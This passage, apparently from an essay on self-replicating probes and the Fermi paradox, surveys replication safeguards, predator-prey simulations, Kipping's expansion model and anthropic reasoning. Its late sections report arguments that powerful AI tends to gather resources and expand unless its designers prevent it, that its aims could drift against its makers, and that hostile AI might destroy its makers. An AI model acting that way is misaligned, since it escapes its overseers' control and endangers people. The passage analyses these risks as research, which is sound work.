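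Tipler intended each probe to stop copying itself once it had made the copies it needed, and then to explore. Even if each probe weighed 100 million tons with fuel, building one for every star in the galaxy would use only about a seventh of the Moon's mass. Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler did. They described what would happen if his plan went wrong, so their argument depends on how likely that is and on whether fear of it would stop everyone from releasing probes.

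### Whether the makers could keep control

Wiley defended Tipler's first answer, arguing that a simple checksum might be enough to keep a mutated machine from ever starting to work. A checksum is a number calculated from the machine's instructions, and it changes if they change. Ordinary computer memory leaks its charge and has to be rewritten thousands of times a second, yet errors that go undetected and uncorrected are very rare.

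Wiley also compared the probes with cells. Exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. He concluded that the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, and lower still because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead.

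The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is weak. It assumes that copying stops once every star has a probe. If the probes stay for a billion years and replace themselves every thousand years, they make 10¹⁷ copies, ten times the number of cell divisions in a human life. There is also no reason to expect building a spacecraft from an asteroid to go wrong as rarely as cell division. Evolution refined the body's defences against cancer over hundreds of millions of years, during which countless animals died of it, and the first probe builders would have no such experience. A tumour also normally dies with its host, while a runaway probe could spread to other stars.

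Wiley's other reply was that a probe cleverer than any human would notice if one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. He argued that if we can't imagine a group of wise humans exploring the galaxy and turning into a cancer, we shouldn't imagine it of the probes. This deals with accidents that an intelligent machine would want to correct. It is less reassuring to makers who fear that the machine's own aims will drift, because the machine would then be using its intelligence against them.

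In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) relied on error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. One of his examples, the Golay code, turns 12 binary digits into 23 and can correct any three errors among them. With enough redundancy, engineers can make copying errors as rare as they like. He also proposed storing the control program in memory that the machine cannot rewrite.

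In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) proposed a further safeguard modelled on telomeres, the caps on human chromosomes. Telomeres shorten each time a cell divides, which limits how many times it can divide. Ellery's machines would have an electromechanical counterpart that degrades their memory after a set number of generations. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes* he acknowledged that other layers of protection were still needed.

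A counter that stops probes from copying themselves after a set number of generations could not both let them cross the galaxy and prevent runaway growth. The crossing takes 1,000 generations at 100 light years a flight and 20,000 at 5 light years, but 120 doublings are enough to use up the galaxy. If the counter were set at 24 generations, Ellery's figure for filling the galaxy, and each machine made two copies, the last generation would number about 17 million, but the probes would stop long before they had crossed the galaxy. The makers would need a different rule, such as one probe per star, and would have to rely on every machine to follow it.

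### Whether the probes would fail by themselves

Some critics have argued that the probes would not spread far even if someone released them. In Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that some machines would start to eat others, because machines would be a richer source of parts than rock. They also argued from thermodynamics that perfect self-repair would need infinite energy. But the probes don't need perfect self-repair, only errors rare enough for the copying to continue. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed a similar scenario in 2005, in which mutant predators stop exploring and a food web of probes develops in one corner of the galaxy.

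Wiley objected that the predators would have trouble catching the original probes, which fly outward from home at full speed in every direction. Nothing can hunt them between the stars. They are vulnerable when they stop to copy themselves, but the predators have to stop for the same reason.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated the idea on a network of stars, using the equations that ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. In their simplest form, with $x$ prey and $y$ predators, these are

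$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - bxy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cxy - dy$$

The prey multiply at rate $a$ and the predators die off at rate $d$. The terms in $xy$ describe their encounters, which remove prey and feed predators. The two populations can hold steady only at $x = d/c$ and $y = a/b$, both nonzero, because predators that eat nearly all their prey starve. Forgan added a limit on how many probes each star could support and let both kinds travel between stars. Depending on the rates, the populations either oscillated or settled down, but large numbers of prey could survive throughout the galaxy. He called predation "weak at best" as a solution to the Fermi paradox.

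*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) points out that if the numbers of predator and prey probes oscillate, we might be living at a time when both are scarce. This is possible, but earlier peaks should have left wreckage and abandoned mines in the solar system.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, expected the probes' hardware to deteriorate over the generations. Kowald, who works on the biology of ageing, started from ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build its proteins. Ribosomes are partly protein themselves, so inaccurate ones build even less accurate successors. If accuracy falls below a certain threshold, errors accumulate until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above that threshold, where the error rate stabilizes.

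In his model of a probe, each generation works a fixed fraction $a$ as well as the one before, so its condition after $n$ generations is $S = a^n$. The time it needs to build the next one is

$$T = \frac{k}{S - S_d}$$

where $k$ sets the overall pace and $S_d$ is the condition at which copying stops altogether. Kowald assumed a loss of 5 per cent per generation, a breakdown at 10 per cent of the original condition, and flights of 5 light years that take 500 years each. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and they never get as far as 225.

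The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent loss per generation. With a loss of 0.01 per cent, the same probes would last for about 23,000 generations, enough to cross the galaxy. If they flew 100 light years at a time, they could cross it even with a loss of about 0.2 per cent. The loss need not accumulate if each machine checks its work against fixed standards, such as the wavelength of light, instead of against its parent. For two centuries, engineers have used machine tools to build more accurate ones.

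Ellery answered Kowald with error-correcting codes, but these protect only the instructions, and Kowald's probes deteriorate without any change in their software. Kowald accepted that engineers could prevent the decline. He argued that they wouldn't bother, because greater accuracy means more equipment and slower copying, and nobody with a limited lifespan cares much about a report that arrives after 40,000 years. His explanation, though mathematical, therefore depends on what every civilization would choose.

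Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, suggested that the number of lineages that survive a series of dangers falls as a power of the number of dangers. With an inverse-square law, one in ten thousand would survive a hundred dangers. But he did not model how the probes would spread, and survivors that copy themselves could soon make up for such losses.

### Whether every civilization would refrain

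Tipler's opponents therefore need the release probability $q$ to be low. If $n$ civilizations have arisen and each decides independently, the chance that none of them ever releases probes is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}$$

If each of a thousand civilizations has a one in a thousand chance of releasing probes, there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. If each has a one in a hundred chance, the chance that none does falls to about 0.005 per cent.

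Hart had already objected that explanations based on motive have to hold for every species at every time. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that Jason Wright and colleagues called the assumption of such uniform behaviour the "monocultural fallacy" in 2014. The formula shows that Hart's objection is sometimes too strong. If only ten civilizations have ever existed, and each had a one in ten chance of releasing probes, there is still about a one in three chance that none did. With a million civilizations, that chance of release, $q$, has to be around one in a million to give a similar result. Hart's objection is therefore most serious for people who believe, as Sagan did, that civilizations are common.

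In his letter to Physics Today, Michael Gerver based his estimate of $q$, less than one in ten billion, on how hard it was to get $30 billion for fusion research or particle physics, which might produce results in 10 or 20 years. A probe would take 10,000. Benford likewise saw no sign that humans plan research on such a scale. This is good evidence about a single decision, but a long-lived civilization can decide many times. If the chance of a launch is only one in a million per century, the chance over a million years is about 1 per cent. The cost would also fall if self-copying machines were already in use for mining. For $q$ to be as small as Gerver suggested, civilizations would have to be short-lived or permanently unwilling.

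Wiley went to the other extreme, assuming that at least a tenth of all societies send out probes, with colonies counted as separate societies. He calculated that between 100 and 100 billion probes should be in the solar system now. To support the one-tenth figure, he argued that the technology is too useful to ignore and that a society should have it within 200 to 500 years of becoming technological, so only very short-lived societies would miss it. He expected colonies to build probes even sooner. Most of this shows only that societies could build probes and leaves open whether they would choose to release them.

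Benford also suggested a compromise in which civilizations release probes but keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home, so that the galaxy could contain thousands of separate "spheres of self-interest". This would explain the absence of probes here only if none of the limits ever failed and we were outside every sphere. If each sphere had a radius of about 1,000 light years, some 2,500 of them would cover an area equal to that of the galaxy's disc. With a thousand scattered at random, our chance of being outside them all would be about two in three, and with five thousand it would be about one in seven.

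Sagan and Newman can also question whether civilizations' decisions are independent. If releasing probes is suicidal, and anyone clever enough to build them can see it, all civilizations have the same reason to refrain. If we think there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is that obvious, then there is at least about a 10 per cent chance that nobody has released any, however many civilizations there have been. Human behaviour gives some reason to doubt that civilizations would refrain, since governments built nuclear weapons knowing that a war could destroy them. And if Tipler's restraints work, releasing probes isn't suicidal.

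According to Kipping, Sagan and Newman also proposed that some civilizations build machines to hunt down self-copying probes released by reckless ones. If older civilizations policed the galaxy, only those that arose before the policing began would have had to choose not to release probes. If there were ten of these, each with a one in a hundred chance of releasing probes, the chance that none did would be about 90 per cent.

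Kipping rejects this based on Forgan's simulation, but the predators in that simulation die out when they run short of prey. Predators that could also live off asteroids would not starve, and could wipe out the probes. To catch a runaway probe before its descendants scattered, they would need to be stationed around very many stars. The easiest way to put them there would be to let them copy themselves, which carries all the dangers that made Sagan and Newman's civilizations refuse to build probes. Some of the predators would also probably be in our solar system now, but nobody has noticed any.

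## What the absence of probes shows, and its use in arguments about AI

No one has seen a probe in the solar system. How strongly this supports Tipler's premise that none is there depends on how thoroughly people have looked and on what a probe would be doing.

### How much of the solar system anyone has searched

Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, argued that the search for probes had hardly begun. He expected a visiting probe to be 1 to 10 metres across. The telescopes of 1985 could not have detected one more than an astronomical unit (the distance from the Earth to the Sun) away, and in many cases not even at a hundredth of that distance. He estimated that at least 99.999 per cent of the space out to Pluto was unsearched, along with 99.96 per cent of the surface area of the planets, moons and asteroids.

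The figure for surfaces is less impressive than it looks, because more than 90 per cent of that area is the cloud tops of the four giant planets, where nothing can land. Astronomers had seen about 3 per cent of the solid ground in enough detail. Spacecraft have since photographed nearly all of the Moon and Mars at a resolution of a few metres, though few people have searched the pictures for machines. Open space is still almost unsearched, because a ten-metre object in the asteroid belt is far too faint for any survey to detect.

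Freitas also had a logical objection. The argument says that if extraterrestrials exist they are *probably* here, and if they are here we would *probably* have seen them, and he held that no valid deduction can run through two "probablys". He added that we have no statistics on extraterrestrials from which to get probabilities. But Tipler's argument doesn't have to be a deduction. If $d$ is the chance that we would have noticed a probe that was here, then failing to notice one changes the odds that one is here like this:

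$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1-d)$$

The odds fall by a factor of 100 if $d$ is 0.99 but hardly change if it is 0.001. So Freitas's numbers are a stronger objection than his logic. His logic implies that even a thorough search that found nothing would be uninformative, yet he was calling for such searches.

### Probes that hide, and probes that can't

Perhaps the probes are hiding on purpose. Under the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973, extraterrestrials know about us and leave us alone, as wardens leave the animals in a reserve. Kipping quotes a version from Sagan and Newman, in which travellers deliberately bypassed the solar system because intelligence was evolving here.

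Tipler answered that a probe would probably have arrived long before there was anyone to hide from. If it was equally likely to arrive at any time in the Earth's 4.5 billion years, the chance that it came during the 300,000 years of our species is about 1 in 15,000. This is a good answer if the rule protects only intelligent species. But microbes have lived here for at least 3.5 billion years, so a rule against disturbing any living planet would have applied for most of the Earth's history.

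The zoo hypothesis has a different weakness, which Kipping takes from Duncan Forgan. Every civilization has to obey the rule against contact, across a galaxy that light takes 100,000 years to cross. One early civilization could get around this problem by stationing probes with the same orders at every star. There would then be a probe in our solar system, and we could find out only by searching for it.

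Michael Papagiannis suggested in 1978 that extraterrestrials might be living in the asteroid belt. Freitas pointed out that even large habitats there would look like ordinary asteroids. Tipler replied that building work would give off heat. It would, but a factory using a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would radiate about as much as a sunlit asteroid less than 3 km wide, and the belt has more than 100,000 of those. The factory would be warmer than an asteroid at the same distance from the Sun, so a careful infrared survey might pick it out, but nobody would have found it by chance.

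The argument is therefore weak against a probe that copies itself a few times and then quietly takes measurements. Tipler's probe was meant to contact any species it found, so it should have contacted us by now, but a probe sent only to observe would not need to. The argument is much stronger against machines that keep consuming whatever they find, because the planets and the asteroid belt are still here.

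### From probes to AI

Anyone who expects civilizations to become machines has a reason to expect them to expand conspicuously. Wiley argues that for such civilizations, exploring the galaxy is no longer distinct from settling it. A ship full of intelligent machines doesn't need to report home and wait for colonists. Its crew starts a colony and builds the next ships at the same time, so settlement moves as fast as exploration. We might miss probes that rearrange very little, as Wiley concedes, but a whole population is harder to miss.

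Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, extended the argument to other galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and to automate any task. Their self-copying payload weighs 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn weighs about a gram and can build a large solar-powered factory for making acorns. Fixed launchers send the probe out of the home system, so it carries fuel only for braking. A probe weighing 35 tons at launch can stop from 50 per cent of light speed using nuclear fission, one weighing 15 tons can stop from 80 per cent using fusion, and one weighing 5 kg can stop from 99 per cent using antimatter. They calculated that launching probes to every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's total energy output, and that millions of galaxies are close enough for probes from them to have reached us already.

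The six-hour figure depends on a payload of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg took 500 tons, from Freitas's 1980 design, as a safe upper limit. That is 17 million times heavier, and at the same speeds it raises the energy needed from six hours of sunlight to about 11,000 years of it. An acorn also grows in soil and air that other organisms have prepared, so Katz's question about turning rocks into rockets applies to a small replicator too. Still, 11,000 years is short by astronomical standards, and a civilization that could collect most of its star's light could supply that much energy.

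AI also offers a possible answer to the objection that a wise civilization would decline to release probes. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that a sufficiently powerful AI will tend to expand and gather resources, because these help with nearly any goal, unless its designers take care to prevent this. It adds that even if most aliens are "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", their accidents with AI could be among the largest things visible in the universe. The release probability $q$ would then cover civilizations that lost control of such a machine as well as those that chose to launch one.

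### Whether AI disasters could explain the silence

Some people have proposed the reverse, that nobody is here because civilizations build AI and it destroys them. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever keeps dead matter from becoming a visible, spreading civilization. In his 2010 blog post *Beware Future Filters*, he noted that none of the more than $10^{20}$ old stars we can see has produced such a civilization. If even a tenth of the filter, counted in powers of ten, still lies ahead of us, our chance of getting through is below 1 per cent.

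Hanson credited Katja Grace, who had just finished an undergraduate thesis on the subject, with seeing that a powerful AI hostile to its makers can't be part of that remaining filter. Such an AI would be a spreading civilization, so we would see it or it would already have reached us. The same is true of any fast-spreading swarm of self-copying machines.

Gregory Lewis argued in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should think that expanding AI is the main danger, because many civilizations would have reached our stage without any of them producing such an AI. Conversely, greater confidence that AI is the main danger should make us more inclined to think that the filter is behind us. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, made the same point with Bayesian models in which evidence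 for either danger counts against the other, so someone who has evidence for both should possibly be more optimistic.

None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis allowed that intelligent life might arise on one planet in a googol ($10^{100}$) and then have only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superhuman AI, in which case we would still see no probes.

One reply is that an AI might destroy its makers and then stay in its home system. A commenter on Lewis's essay, posted on the forum LessWrong as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to stimulate its own reward signal and which needs nothing from other stars. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that very advanced AIs may gain so little from further resources that they don't multiply to use them. Hart's objection to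 explanations based on motive applies to these AIs too.

Sergey Ivliev makes a more careful case in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. He was answering the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who had argued that civilizations will hand their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI will see no point in a galactic empire. Ivliev agrees about the empire but thinks the AI would still want backups. Let $p$ be the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that wipes out a civilization confined to one place, $V$ the value it puts on surviving, and $c$ the cost of sending copies of its knowledge and genomes elsewhere. Backups are worth having if

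$$pV > c$$

and Ivliev thinks $c$ is tiny. A 10 kg probe at 1 per cent of light speed has about as much kinetic energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. The inequality leaves out the danger from the probes themselves, which was Sagan and Newman's whole point, though Ivliev expects the AI to limit and audit the copying.

Ivliev expects this expansion to be very hard to see, with small machines that lie dormant for long periods and avoid living planets. He also concludes that no old civilization of this kind arose within reach of us, because otherwise we should expect to find its probes. The first claim weakens the second, because the harder the probes are to detect, the less evidence their apparent absence provides. Freitas's figures suggest that it provides very little. Ivliev lists undetected probes as a possibility and recommends searching the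 Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits. He prefers the explanation that nobody came, since it doesn't require every civilization to show the same restraint, but the explanation that probes are present and undetected doesn't require that either.

### Kipping's model of a filling universe

If machines can cross between galaxies, the absence of an expansion here puts an upper limit on how often expansions begin within range. In June 2026 Kipping published a deliberately simple model of this with three inputs: the spawn rate $\lambda$, which is the number of expansions that begin per galaxy per billion years; the speed $u$ at which the front of each spherical expansion moves; and a chosen start time before which no expansion can begin. The model covers only expansions that prevent observers like us from arising in the places they reach, so it does not apply to quiet probes.

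Let $X$ be the average number of expansions that would have reached a given galaxy by now. If they begin independently, the chance that none has arrived is $e^{-X}$, and the filled fraction of the universe is

$$f = 1 - e^{-X}$$

To find $X$, ignore the expansion of the universe for a moment. A front that set out $s$ years ago now encloses a volume of $\frac{4}{3}\pi u^3 s^3$. With $n$ galaxies per unit of volume, adding up the contributions from every moment in the time $T$ since the start gives

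$$X = \lambda T + \frac{\pi}{3}\, n\, \lambda\, u^3\, T^4$$

The term $\lambda T$ covers expansions that begin in the galaxy itself, and the rest covers those that arrive from outside.

With 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years), a front moving at a tenth of light speed and a period of 9.3 billion years, the outside term is about 243,000 times the other term. Expansions fill half the universe when $X$ reaches 0.69, which requires one start for every 350,000 galaxies. If nothing could travel between galaxies, filling half would require about 0.69 starts per galaxy.

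Early fronts reached more galaxies despite cosmic expansion, because galaxies used to be closer together. In Kipping's full calculation, only about one start per million galaxies is needed. The number needed falls with the cube of the speed, so near the speed of light it is one per billion. At 100 billion stars to a galaxy, that is one star in $10^{17}$ or one in $10^{20}$, compared with Tipler's limit of one in $10^{11}$.

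The 9.3 billion years are counted from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, when the first expansions could begin if evolution took as long as it did on Earth. For a stricter start time, Kipping added the same 4.5 billion years to the formation date of Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five small planets. Slow fronts then fill half the universe if one expansion starts per 240,000 galaxies, so the start time matters much less than the speed of the fronts.

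Multiplying the number of starts by ten takes the universe from half filled to 99.9 per cent filled. Kipping sees a fine-tuning puzzle here, since the spawn rate has to be extraordinarily small for us to exist, and he compares it with the cosmological constant. The comparison seems strained, because any rate below the threshold, including zero, would allow us to exist, and a long chain of unlikely steps can easily produce a very small rate.

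The physicist Jay Olson had published a more elaborate model in 2015. In it, civilizations convert part of the matter they reach into radiation after a delay, and they can compete and follow different strategies. Without these additions, his formula for the filled volume matches Kipping's outside term.

Hanson and colleagues followed in 2021 with the "grabby aliens" model, in which civilizations expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and stop others from arising there. They assumed that evolution has to pass several "hard steps", each unlikely in the time available, so that the chance of passing them all rises as a high power of time. In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged this, arguing that some of the steps may have had to wait for the right conditions on Earth, such as enough oxygen, and may not have been improbable. Kipping prefers a constant spawn rate partly to avoid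 this dispute.

The dispute affects the limit, but expansions would have to be very rare either way. With six hard steps, the rate of new starts rises roughly as the fifth power of time, so most expansions begin late and have little time to spread. In the static version of Kipping's model, filling half the universe then takes about 21 times as many starts, or one per 17,000 galaxies.

### What we could have observed

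Drawing this limit from the fact that nothing has reached us is problematic, because if nobody can arise in a filled region, all observers find themselves in an unfilled one, however full the universe is. Grace's *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* describes two rules for reasoning about such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, the probability of being in a possible world is proportional to the *fraction* of its people, or of some other reference class, who could be you, while under the self-indication assumption it is proportional to the *number* of such people.

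Under self-sampling, we can infer almost nothing about the spawn rate from our being here. Whether the universe is 1 per cent or 99.9 per cent filled, all the observers live in the unfilled part and find that nothing has arrived. But if the machines in the filled regions also count as observers, almost every observer in a nearly full universe would be a machine, and it would be surprising that we are not. A commenter on LessWrong raised this point, asking why we aren't in one of the civilizations that filled the galaxy with observers, if such civilizations exist.

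Telescope observations are better evidence than the absence of probes, because an expansion can be visible before it arrives. In Kipping's model, the expansions whose light has reached us outnumber those that have reached us by a factor of $(c/u)^3$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $u$ is the speed of expansion. At a tenth of light speed, the ratio is a thousand to one. If slow expansions had filled half the universe and changed the appearance of the galaxies they took over, we should be able to see hundreds of them. Ivliev cites a survey of infrared data from the WISE satellite that found no obvious cases of galaxies with much of their starlight turned into waste heat.

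If expansion happens at 99 per cent of light speed, this evidence disappears, because for every hundred expansions that had reached us, only about three more would be visible. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) therefore finds that we should expect an empty sky unless expansion is slow and has already filled much of the universe. One commenter on LessWrong took this as a solution to the Fermi paradox. Another replied that if life were common and spread that fast, nearly all the civilizations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do.

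Self-indication gives a different answer. Kipping assumes that civilizations like ours arise in proportion to the spawn rate, and he multiplies by the unfilled share of the universe, where they can live. Writing $X$ as $k\lambda$, the number of observers is then

$$N(\lambda) \propto \lambda\, e^{-k\lambda}$$

Few civilizations arise when $\lambda$ is small, and almost no room is left for them when it is large. The product is greatest at $k\lambda = 1$, where $f = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent.

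To get a forecast, we have to combine the weighting that produces that peak with what we believed about the spawn rate beforehand. If we considered every power of ten equally likely for that rate, the peak would vanish and all filled fractions would be equally probable, whether 10, 63 or 90 per cent.

Kipping's weighting also holds the release probability $q$ fixed. If $q$ can vary, self-indication favours universes in which civilizations are common but rarely expand, since those contain the most people who look around and find nobody. Grace concluded in her thesis that both assumptions, and a third rule, make the obstacles still ahead of us larger than we would otherwise think. Hanson found this alarming and raised his estimate of the risk of human extinction. With spreading AI ruled out as the obstacle, he was left with candidates such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and he thought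 each was unlikely to stop everyone. He still thought it most likely that nearly all of the filter is behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, but he wasn't willing to risk our future on that guess.
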